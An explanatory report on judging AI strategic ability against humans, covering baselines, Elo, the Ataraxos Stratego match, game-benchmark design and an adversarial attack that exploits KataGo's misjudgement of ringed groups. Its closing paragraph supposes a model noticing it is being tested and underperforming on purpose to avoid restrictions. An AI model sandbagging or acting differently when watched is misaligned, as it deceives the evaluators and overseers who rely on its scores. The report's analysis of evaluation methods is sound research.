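The figures in the table describe skill, but test scores mix skill with luck. The person who comes first out of a hundred is probably skilled and was probably also lucky that day. On a second test they are equally skilled but, on average, no luckier than anyone else, so their score tends to fall. Statisticians call this "regression to the mean".

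The size of the fall depends on the test's reliability, $r$, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, and the average score is $m$, the expected skill of someone who scores $x$ is

$$m + r\,(x - m)$$

At a reliability of 0.5, only half of the top scorer's lead over the average is expected to be skill.

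If a hundred executives each run the same simulated company, and their scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the winner should score about 85. If the reliability is 0.5, meaning that skill accounts for half the variance in scores, the winner's expected score in a second simulation is only 72.5. The most skilled of the hundred is probably someone else. Skill has a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the most skilled executive should have a true level of about 78.

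An AI system that averages 75 over many runs scores below the winner's 85. It would still be favoured to beat the winner in a rematch, but it would be worse than the most skilled executive. The tester cannot identify that executive from one attempt per person.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt on each task with a model's average over six runs. The winning expert may well have been lucky and done worse on a second try, so the baseline is probably higher than those experts' usual performance. This partly offsets the small sample, but the baseline is probably still lower than what the best people in the field could achieve.

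People rarely make this correction unprompted. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a student, Julie, who read fluently at the age of four. Most people guess that her grade average as a graduating senior will be as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Admirers of successful executives can make the same mistake. Kahneman and Klein write that many celebrated strategic decisions made on gut feeling owe more to luck than to genius. If 10,000 executives each made ten decisions by tossing a coin, and each decision had an even chance of working out, about ten would have a perfect record.

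More testing helps. Averaging over $k$ equally good tests raises the reliability to

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Using four simulations instead of one would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and using nine would raise it to 0.9. It also helps to choose the best people on one set of cases and then compare them with the AI on a new set, because the luck that helped them get chosen won't carry over. Both remedies require a lot of time from experts who have little to spare.

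### Giving people a fair test

Testers have to get the best performance out of people, just as they do with models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, and say that much of it would apply to other fields. For human comparisons, they draw heavily on guidance from Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025). They warn that a poorly motivated or badly equipped human group produces an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of strategy, the same mistake would help a company advertise its model as superhuman.

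Small samples give noisy baselines, so Wei and colleagues recommend a power calculation, which works out in advance how many people the test needs. Even if the system's level is known exactly, a tester needs about 32 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the system is half a standard deviation above the average expert. McCaslin and colleagues also want the report to define "expert" and state how the testers recruited people, since experts from one research group may share blind spots.

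Pay varies widely. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills relevant to biosecurity, the developers paid biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience $200 per task, with a five-hour limit, so someone who used all five hours earned $40 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn put their experts' pay at $119 an hour. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example of a good report, experts earn $200 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $200 for high scores. None of these rates would do much to motivate a leading chief executive, who might try harder if the scores were public.

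Preparation and time limits can decide a close contest. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, then limited both people and models to 40 hours of computing and 120 hours of elapsed time. A test of strategy should allow as much time as the real decision would, since two days is ample for answering a rival's price cut but far too short for planning a merger.

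Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and systems the same instructions, answer format and tools, but identical conditions aren't always fair. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* repeats Firestone's distinction between performance (the score on a task) and competence (the underlying ability). A diplomat who normally negotiates by telephone and over dinner may do badly when she has to type every offer into a text box, because her score would depend partly on her typing as well as her skill at negotiating.

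If people are supposed to work without AI, the testers need to check that they do. *ABC-Bench* did this by using screenshots from Upwork, the freelancing site, and comparing people's answers with AI-generated responses.

McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to report the average human score and its uncertainty, the time and tools people had, how the testers motivated them, and any differences between the human and machine versions of the test. If no humans took part, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which concludes that claims of superhuman language understanding lacked adequate grounds, adds a recommendation that matters more for strategy. Researchers should publish each person's answers so that others can work out the best and worst scores. *ABC-Bench* plots its models against the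 average expert, which is sensible for biosecurity but cannot show whether a model beat the best expert.

Official guidance covers this in less detail. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document, lists expert capability assessments as a separate kind of evaluation that needs specialists to judge whether a system performs at a professional level. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* excludes such assessments from its scope.

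### Individuals, teams, crowds and people with AI

A system should be compared with the strongest individual if the question is whether it could replace the best person in a job, and with the strongest team if the question is whether it could out-plan an institution. The second comparison is closer to Weinstein-Raun's "best groups of humans". The choice of reference can change the verdict. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, a post on LessWrong, places people and models on one scale, using scores from technical and scientific benchmarks. It puts domain experts at 2.54, a committee of them at 2.97 and top performers at 4.53. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, is at 2.81, above the typical expert but below the committee. These estimates are rough and do not cover strategy, but they suggest that a committee of ordinary experts can be far weaker than one exceptional person.

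Testing real teams is expensive, and the best-of-$n$ problem is worse for teams than for individuals. A tester who hires five people to work together has tested only one team, and has no reason to expect it to be better than the average team of its kind.

A crowd is a group whose members answer separately and whose answers someone then combines. It is the right reference for asking whether a system knows more than people already know between them. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If the shared error has a standard deviation of $s$ and each person's own error has one of $d$, the average of $n$ people has a typical error of

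$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{d^2}{n}}$$

Suppose 25 managers forecast a product's sales, with a shared error of 10 units and individual errors of 20. One manager is typically off by about 22 units, and the average of their forecasts by about 11. With a million managers, the average would still be off by 10, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error. Crowds are also much better at forecasting than at choosing plans. If half of a company's directors want to buy a rival and half want to sell the company to it, their choices can't be averaged into a useful plan.

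A fourth reference is people using AI, who can be compared with people without AI or with the AI alone. The first comparison, which NAAIMES calls a human uplift study, shows whether the system makes its users better. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about such trials and found methodological problems at every stage. The second comparison shows whether the people still contribute anything.

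In a boardroom test, directors might average 60 points without AI and 70 with it, while the AI alone averages 65. The system has beaten the unaided directors, but the company should keep them because they add five points to the AI's score. If the AI alone averages 75 instead, the directors are making its advice worse.

*AI Evaluation with Humans* argues that research should move away from habitually testing a lone AI against a lone human, because this comparison builds in the expectation that a successful system will replace people. A commenter on Weinstein-Raun's post pointed out that such a test also leaves out the AI tools that people would have against a hostile agent.

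## What does beating a champion at a game show?

Board and card games avoid most of the problems with using human experts as a benchmark. Ratings identify the best players, both sides follow the same rules, and nobody has to judge who won. A match against a champion is therefore the cleanest available test of whether a machine is better than the best person at a strategic task. The strength of the evidence depends on how many games they play and how hard people have looked for the program's weaknesses.

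### From a score to a rating gap

If player A's Elo rating is $D$ points above player B's, the formula predicts that A's average score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, will be

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

With equal ratings, $E$ is 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. After each game, the rating system compares the player's actual score, $S$, with the prediction and changes the rating to

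$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K(S - E)$$

where $K$ sets how fast ratings move. With $K$ at 20, someone rated 2,200 who beats someone rated 2,400 gains 15 points, because the formula expected her to score only 0.24.

A program often arrives at a match without a rating. Anyone who wants to know how far ahead of the champion it is can run the formula backwards from its average score, $s$:

$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

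Elo ratings put all players on a single scale, a strong assumption that doesn't hold in some games. If Anna scores three points against Boris for every one he scores against her, and Boris does equally well against Clara, the formula predicts that Anna will score nine points against Clara for every one Clara scores against her.

### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

Stratego is a two-player board game about war. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10-by-10 board, and the players then take turns moving one piece. They can see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranking one usually leaves the board. Whoever captures the enemy flag wins. A player can arrange the 40 pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways, while an opponent's two hidden cards in Texas hold'em poker can form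 only 1,326 combinations.

The program Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands in July 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. Its makers, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), announced the result that November in the preprint *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, which they later retitled *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026, as Zewe (2026) reported in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

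Niemeijer is about as good a human reference as any game can offer. He has won four world championships and 15 Dutch ones, and has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He also had the advantage of knowing that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, because Sokota and colleagues had told him so. If he found a weakness, he could exploit it repeatedly. They spread the games over three weeks to give him time to rest and prepare, and paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

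He earned $1,300. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, scoring 17 out of 20, or 0.85. That score corresponds to a gap of about 300 Elo points under the formula.

Twenty games is a small sample, so the gap is uncertain. The individual scores (fifteen 1s, four halves and one 0) have a standard deviation of 0.28. Dividing that by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of 0.062 for the average score. A rough 95% range for the average is therefore 0.73 to 0.97, which corresponds to a gap of about 170 to 615 Elo points. The Elo range extends much further above the estimate than below it because each extra hundredth of a point per game corresponds to more Elo points as the score approaches 1.

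There is much less doubt that Ataraxos was better than Niemeijer at all. It won 15 of the 16 games that weren't draws. If each player had been equally likely to win each of those games, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 would have been 17 in 65,536, or about 0.03%. This calculation assumes the games were independent, but Sokota and colleagues point out that they weren't, because Niemeijer changed his play as he learned. Since only he could learn, his adjustments probably made the test harder for Ataraxos.

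Soon after the match, from 1 to 3 August, people attending the 2025 world championship could also play the program. According to the paper, it won 38 games, lost 2 and drew none. Chip.pl's *Padł ostatni bastion. AI pokonało ludzkość w grze Stratego* (2026) also gives 38 wins in 40 games, but Infobae gives 39 wins and 2 losses. These games matter because a program might beat one champion only because it happens to do well against that player's style. The attendees played in a variety of styles, but they were weaker than Niemeijer on average, and the games were a demonstration rather than a formal test.

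The 300-point figure applies to this pair of players and doesn't generalise well to other opponents. Good Stratego players have to randomise, as poker players do when they bluff, so weaker players win more often than they would at chess. Sokota and colleagues call Elo "useful but flawed" for Stratego, partly because randomising narrows the margins. Anna's nine-to-one lead over Clara might then be only six to one. Adding 300 points to Niemeijer's rating to predict how Ataraxos would do against a club player would probably overestimate its score.

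The size of the lead also depends heavily on the game. Sokota and colleagues trained another program for Barrage, a quicker version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, and played a 50-game series against each of three of the four top-ranked humans. They began without the part of the program that looks ahead during play. This version beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws, which is weak evidence on its own because a player has about a 28% chance of winning at least 26 of 47 decisive games against an equal opponent. The full program then played him in another 50 games, winning 31, losing 14 and drawing 5. That implies a gap of about 120 points, against the same man and with the same general method.

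### How Ataraxos plays, and what it cost

Ataraxos learned Stratego without any human games. One neural network arranged the pieces and another moved them, and the two played 163 million games against themselves. After each batch of games, training made the choices that had led to wins more likely. In a game with hidden information, this method tends to cycle between strategies, because any habit can be countered. If the program bluffs more, calling its bluffs becomes a better strategy, and then bluffing stops working. Sokota and colleagues reduced this cycling by penalising the networks for becoming too predictable and by limiting how much they could change in one step. As training went on, they relaxed the penalty and allowed only smaller changes.

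A third network then learned to guess hidden pieces by training on games Ataraxos played against itself, where the true identity of every piece is recorded. Before each move in a real game, this network produces a set of plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. For each candidate move, Ataraxos plays the game forward from those arrangements, up to 40 moves ahead, and averages its evaluations of the resulting positions. It then shifts its choice towards the moves that scored well. This process took about 1.26 seconds per move in the match, faster than people play.

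Looking ahead raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, measured against a fixed computer opponent. It helped only because Sokota and colleagues kept the search close to what the move network would have chosen on its own. Without that limit, the rating fell to 1,733, well below that of the version that didn't look ahead, because the search found moves that worked well against the program's model of its opponent but badly against other opponents.

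Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Google DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, trained on 1,024 nodes of specialised chips for two to three months, at a cost that Sokota and colleagues estimate at $3 million to $4.5 million. That estimate is approximate because it relies on one DeepNash developer's memory of how long the run took, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. The two programs have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

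### What earlier claims rested on

Programs have been beating famous players for almost thirty years, on evidence of very uneven quality.

| System | Game | Human opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Chess | World champion Garry Kasparov | 3½–2½ over six games |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Go | Lee Sedol, holder of 18 world titles | 4–1 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Two-player poker | Four leading professionals | Well ahead after 120,000 hands |
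| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player poker | Professionals, five at a time | Ahead after 10,000 hands |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | StarCraft II, a video game of war | Players on the public online ladder | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| DeepNash, 2022 | Stratego | Visitors to the website Gravon | 42 wins in 50 games |
| Cicero, 2022 | Diplomacy | Members of an online league | Top 10% |
| Ataraxos, 2025 | Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss |

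Deep Blue's victory is the most famous of these and statistically the weakest. It won two games, lost one and drew three, which implies a lead of about 60 Elo points. The rough 95% range runs from 140 points below Kasparov to about 310 above him, so the match did not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player. AlphaGo's 4–1 win is not decisive either, because a player has a 19% chance of winning at least four of five games against an equal opponent. Few people now doubt that computers play both games better than any human, because of later developments. For example, a later version of AlphaGo beat the world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017, as CNRS News recounts, and chess programs kept improving long after Deep Blue retired.

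It takes many hands of poker to show who is better because the cards often decide who wins. Brown and Sandholm, who built the poker program Pluribus, used a statistical method to remove much of this luck from its results. Even so, its average profit over 10,000 hands was only about 1.9 times the standard error. This supports the claim that Pluribus was winning, but it is hard to say by how much.

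AlphaStar and Cicero were tested against large populations of players instead of a champion. AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked players, which is remarkable but still short of the very best. Cicero, built by Meta, played Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them. This makes Diplomacy closer to everyday strategy than any other game in the table. Clubic notes that Meta presented Cicero as a human-level player, which was fair given that it placed in the top tenth.

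DeepNash's results show how much a score depends on the opponents. Axios' *Two new AI systems beat humans at complex games* (2022) reported on it together with Cicero, and Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* claimed mastery in its headline. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games, a score of at least 0.84, which is almost identical to Ataraxos's score against Niemeijer. But most serious players had left Gravon by then, and the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents didn't know that they were playing a machine or that anyone was recording the results, so they had no reason to try especially hard or to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer.

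The significance of a high leaderboard rank therefore depends on how good the remaining players are. Straka and Schmid, in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, call their program superhuman because it ranked first among more than 5,000 players of an online strategy game. That is better evidence than third place among 25, but a long series against the best of the 5,000 would make it more convincing. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, did test their program, Obscuro, against the world's best at Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

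What a win shows also depends on the exact rules. In 2022, a program beat world champions at bridge, but in a version without the bidding, in which partners describe their cards to each other in a very limited code. Many players find bidding the hardest part of the game.

### Exploitability

All these results measure how a program does against the people who happened to play it. Exploitability measures how it would do against the worst opponent it could possibly meet. Take a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $u(\sigma,\tau)$ be the average result for a player who uses strategy $\sigma$ against an opponent who uses $\tau$, and let $v$ be the average result that a perfect player can guarantee. Then

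$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau}\, u(\sigma,\tau)$$

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a perfect player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing each option at random a third of the time. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The random strategy has an exploitability of zero because no opponent can do better than break even against it.

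Suppose the champion plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply is to play paper every time. It wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so the champion loses an average of 0.25 points per round, which is the champion's exploitability. A program that only plays paper would beat this champion in a long match, with an implied lead of about 90 Elo points. But a beginner who noticed the pattern could then beat the program every time by playing scissors.

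The perfect random player would only break even with the champion. So the player who wins most against people may not be the hardest to beat, and a match against a champion measures how well a player wins against people much better than how hard that player is to beat.

DeepMind (2022) designed DeepNash, a Stratego program, to approach a Nash equilibrium, because a player who reached one would win at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent did. Researchers can't check exactly how close such a program has come, because calculating its exploitability means finding the best possible reply to its strategy, and Stratego is much too large for that. They can instead train an attacker to play against the program. If the attacker wins often, the program is exploitable, but if it fails, a better attacker might still succeed.

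The guarantee also does not hold when there are more than two players. In six-player poker, someone who follows an equilibrium perfectly can still lose money if two of the others change their strategies at the same time, even without meaning to help each other. The only evidence that Pluribus played well was therefore its results. Companies and governments nearly always have several rivals, so the guarantee does not hold for them either.

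In a few games, a program can be compared directly with perfect play. Nim is a children's game in which players take matches from heaps and, in the usual version, whoever takes the last match wins. The winning method is to write the size of each heap in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), a perfect player takes two matches from the first heap, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes research that used Nim to test game-playing AI in this way, and the researchers concluded that learning from patterns alone was not enough. A program could beat every human who plays it and still misplay positions that a ten-line program gets right.

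### The hole in KataGo

The best-known demonstration of exploitability comes from Go, a game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. During training, the attacker could query KataGo's network without limit, while KataGo stayed fixed.

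The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings strong enough to beat any human, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, which wins against KataGo by exploiting a flaw in how the program judges stones that form a closed loop. The attacker builds a small living group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring, and its estimate of its own winning chances stays high until it is too late to save those stones.

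People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help. By the Elo formula, this implies that he is about 460 points stronger than a program that professionals cannot beat, which is absurd. KataGo beats the professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors, and giving each player a single rating cannot describe that cycle. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) argues that weaknesses like this are worth studying because people increasingly rely on AI for things much more important than Go.

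The weakness proved difficult to fix. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence, repeated rounds of training against fresh attackers, and a network with a different design. The defences helped against existing attacks, but newly trained attackers still won between 78% and 91% of their games, depending on the defence. Most of these attackers used some variation on the ring.

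KataGo still counts as superhuman despite this weakness. No professional had beaten it by ordinary means, and for years nobody knew the weakness was there. But "superhuman" can mean either that a program beats every known human or that nothing can beat it. A match can support the first claim, while the second requires either a mathematical proof or a long and well-funded failure to find an attack.

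There is good evidence for the first claim about Ataraxos and some for the second. Niemeijer knew that the program's strategy was fixed and had three weeks to look for a weakness, which is more than most programs' opponents get. In Barrage, he had already played 50 games against a version that arranged its pieces the same way, and he still lost the second series by more than the first. But 20 or 100 games is far fewer than the Go attacker needed. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, so anyone with enough computing power can train an attacker against Ataraxos.

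Which claim matters more depends on the situation. A company that lets an AI agent handle thousands of price negotiations should worry about exploitability, because suppliers can practise on the agent and share whatever works. People trying to stop a hostile agent, however, might get only one attempt, against a system they couldn't examine beforehand. A trick nobody had discovered wouldn't help them much, so the agent's strength against ordinary human play would be the better measure of the danger.

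### What carries over to strategy outside games

A program that beats a champion at one game is usually useless at anything else. The Decoder observes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, does not play poker, and that the poker program DeepStack does not play chess. The method behind Ataraxos also produced strong programs for Barrage, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, but each game needed its own training run. The Hanabi and *dou dizhu* tests also included no comparison with humans. In *dou dizhu*, Sokota and colleagues compared their program with other programs. In Hanabi, copies of the program played with one another and came close to the maximum of 25 points, but that score doesn't measure how well they would cooperate with people.

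Zewe writes that Ataraxos could someday help people with military manoeuvres, business negotiations or cybersecurity. Sokota and colleagues say such uses require a fast and accurate simulator of the problem. Their Stratego simulator can update millions of board positions a second because the game's rules fit on a few pages and cover everything that can happen. No such rules cover a hostile takeover, where the target's founder may give an interview, a regulator may change her mind, or a third company may make a better offer. Military wargames with open-ended moves rely on human umpires for the same reason.

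A simulator doesn't have to be perfect. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos under a rule that declares a draw after 100 moves without a battle. The match used a limit of 200, but the program did better for having trained with the shorter one. Errors about the opponent are more dangerous. Unrestrained search lowered Ataraxos's rating by hundreds of points even with a perfect model of the rules, only because it relied too heavily on its model of the other player. The better a planner is at optimising, the more thoroughly it will exploit such an error. Outside games, a planner's model of its rivals is nearly always worse than the one Ataraxos had.

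A game's goal is known in advance, which is easy to take for granted. In Stratego, capturing the flag is worth the same to every player, so the program doesn't have to choose a goal. A manufacturer negotiating with its only battery supplier has to decide what counts as winning. If it pushes the price down by a fifth, the supplier might go bankrupt within two years. A good purchasing director would consider that a failure, even though it would score as a success for a program trained to minimise the price.

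Ataraxos also played so many games of Stratego in its week of training that a person playing ten a day would need almost 45,000 years to match the total. No AI system could get that much practice from real wars or mergers. General-purpose language models, which developers increasingly test on suites of games, start from a broad knowledge of the world rather than from nothing. Their results may be better evidence of how AI handles unfamiliar situations, even when the models play each game much worse than a specialist program does.

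Still, Ataraxos removes one common reason to think that machines won't surpass people at strategy. Bluffing, reading an opponent and taking calculated risks with very little information used to look like human strengths, but players now say that Ataraxos succeeds with bluffs that people consider far too risky. Where part of a real problem has fixed rules, a clear score and a good simulator, there is no obvious reason for the best humans to stay ahead. Likely candidates include bidding in some kinds of auction and attacking or defending a simulated computer network. The price of training suggests that once a simulator exists, going from mediocre to better than any human could cost less than a used car and take a few weeks.

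## How are strategy benchmarks for language models built?

Ataraxos needed a new training run for every game, but researchers can test the same general-purpose language model on a chess position, a wargame map or a simulated company without retraining it. Outside a few established games, there are no championships for the model to enter, so researchers have to build their own tests. They name the ability they want to measure, choose tasks that require it, keep the answers out of the models' training data, standardize the software that runs the model, decide how to score the results, find people for comparison, and check that scores can go higher than the best of those people achieved. A mistake at any of these steps can make a model look better or worse at strategy than it is.

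### Naming an ability and choosing tasks

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits strategic reasoning into three abilities: understanding the situation, judging what kind of opponent one faces, and generating a policy, or course of action. It has separate questions for each ability, because one can't tell from a record of wins and losses which ability a player was weak in. The policy questions, called PGG-Bench, make up only 364 of the 1,208 questions, and their results look very different from the rest, but Yin and colleagues sometimes write about PGG-Bench as if it were a complete test of strategic reasoning.

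The questions come from MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargaming platform with records of more than 400,000 battles. For a question about the situation, the model might see a map and have to judge which side is stronger. For questions about the opponent, the model either reads part of a player's record and infers whether that player likes risk, or is told the player's attitude to risk and predicts the next move. PGG-Bench includes games with hidden information and games in which allies have to coordinate, and it requires written plans as well as multiple-choice answers.

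Separate questions make diagnosis easier, but someone could answer all of them well and still lose the battle. Yin and colleagues also built an agent around one language model and had it play whole battles in 16 scenarios. It won about 41% of the time against demonstration programs. That figure doesn't measure the model alone, because the model set objectives and hand-written code turned them into detailed plans.

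Chess researchers often study the tasks that are easiest to score. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classifies 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026, covering people and conventional programs as well as language models. Of these, 63 deal with choosing a move, 43 with assessing a position, 17 with longer-term planning and 9 with explaining a decision, with some counted under more than one heading. A chess engine can grade any move in seconds, but there is no comparable tool for grading a plan. The counts depend on judgement, since nobody independently repeated the whole classification. They also reflect what researchers have studied, so the low count for planning is not evidence that models can't plan.

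A strong move doesn't prove that the player had a plan. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite Ruoss and colleagues, who trained a neural network to play chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves, and Jenner and colleagues, who found that another chess network, Leela Chess Zero, chooses its move using internal signals about moves still to come. Two programs can therefore play equally well while working quite differently. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know who wins, but it matters for predicting play in an unfamiliar situation, where a player who relies on recognising patterns may have no other way to choose a move.

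Business simulations require planning more directly, because early decisions limit later ones. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) uses Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player runs a battery maker for eight years. An established technology brings in about 80% of the revenue and a new one about 20%. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget too small to fund everything. Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the established batteries. Sales of the new technology can start growing quickly by then, but only if the player began funding it early and kept going. The simulation ends early if the player makes very inaccurate forecasts or loses money for three years in a row.

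*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) made the agent's job much broader. The agent runs a software start-up for 500 simulated days, beginning with $1 million and no customers, and is scored on the cash left at the end. The tastes of its 26 customer groups change, and it can't see their satisfaction directly, so it has to work out what they want from cancellations, sales records and posts on a simulated social network. The agent can write programs to analyse this data, and some agents wrote fairly elaborate cash forecasts.

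Chen and colleagues also looked for signs of planning in the agents' notes, partly by counting the word "if". The two models they singled out as stronger used it more often than three weaker ones. The measure is crude because an agent can write down contingencies and never act on them, but its use shows how few good ways there are to measure planning.

Game suites cover more kinds of opponent. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs one called Game Arena with Google DeepMind. It opened with chess in 2025 and has since added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which hidden "werewolves" lie to the other players about who they are. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, chess is supposed to test logical thinking, Werewolf to test communication and lie detection, and poker to test how models handle risk. These labels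 are rough, because a language model can lose at chess when it gets a bishop's position wrong, which isn't really a failure of strategy.

Csaszar and colleagues object that business simulations test performance against known payoffs, whereas real strategists face unknown outcomes. This seems right. In the simulation, the new battery technology pays off for a patient investor because somebody programmed it to, while a real company may fund a new technology for eight years and find that it never works. A simulation can still test whether an agent chooses sensibly and follows through, but not whether it would pick the right technology in a real market.

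### Keeping the answers out of training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test's questions or answers. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the best human expert gets 65 right. A model would get 55% right on fresh questions, but it has memorised the answers to 30 of the benchmark's questions. It gets those 30 right plus 55% of the other 70, for a total of 68 or 69, so it appears to beat the expert.

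Models were likely to know Back Bay Battery already, because teaching notes and student write-ups about it are easy to find. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win it, four gave detailed and largely correct descriptions. Allen and McDonald therefore disguised the simulation by renaming the company "EnergyCo", calling supercapacitors "Quantum Storage Cells", and rewriting the introductory briefing from scratch. When they asked about the EnergyCo simulation, none of the six models gave useful advice. Four described an invented simulation, and two said they had never heard of it.

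This check shows only that the new name doesn't prompt a model to recall the original solution. During the test, a model also sees the structure of the case, in which a battery maker with two technologies and three groups of customers has eight years to divide its research budget. A business professor would recognise that structure under any name, and a model might too. A better check would be to show each model the full disguised briefing and ask whether it resembles any published case. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that no disguise is perfect, but argue that leaks would mostly affect the absolute scores, not the differences between models. That would support using the benchmark to rank models, but comparing models with people depends on the absolute scores.

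Chess has the same problem on a larger scale, since the internet is full of annotated games. Researchers respond by changing the game. In Chess960, for example, the pieces on the back row start shuffled, so memorised openings are useless. Ciancarini and Pareschi found 28 groups of language-model studies, 13 of which test whether a model's skill generalises, survives such changes or comes from memory.

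A benchmark can also become contaminated after publication. Chen and colleagues published every agent's complete decision record in CEO-Bench. They also used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events, for every run. An agent that pays for market research will therefore find the same customer groups in the same order each time. A future model trained on those records would have information about the market that no founder could have. Allen and McDonald recommend generating new scenarios with varied settings and restricting access to the simulation, which would make such memorising much less useful.

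### Fixing the harness and the instructions

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test, and it can affect the score as much as the choice of model does. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long task. The higher score suggests that the puzzles are too easy for Astra, even though the lower one suggests that it fails more than a third of the time.

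A model can do worse in a more polished harness. Chen and colleagues wrote a minimal harness for CEO-Bench that wipes the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, leaving only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. They also tested Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for their own models. Both agents took far fewer steps per simulated day and made less money than in the minimal harness. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause was the tools' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineers.

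Changing only the instructions can change a ranking. Allen and McDonald first told the models only to make the strategic decisions for the coming year, then ran the test again with an added instruction to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had neglected the new technology, did slightly better. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, the best model in the original test, did much worse because it now neglected the old batteries and lost its job early.

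Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The appropriate amount of effort depends on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to compare models, they should all get the same simple setup. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated economy in which AI agents run competing firms, gives every firm the same rules apart from its name, its role and the list of other firms, and offers no advice on strategy. But a laboratory that wants to rule out superhuman strategy should try several harnesses and report the highest score, because anyone who obtains the model can do the same. It should choose the final harness before seeing the test tasks, or the harness may contain knowledge of the answers.

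A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It might then be more careful than usual because it expects somebody to read the transcript, or gamble recklessly because no real money is at stake. It could also do badly on purpose if it believes a high score would lead to restrictions. Recognising a test is different from contamination, because a model can recognise that a situation is artificial without having learned any of the answers. The *CoffeeBench* instructions begin by telling each agent that it runs a business in a long-running simulation, so the agents don't have to work out that the situation is artificial.

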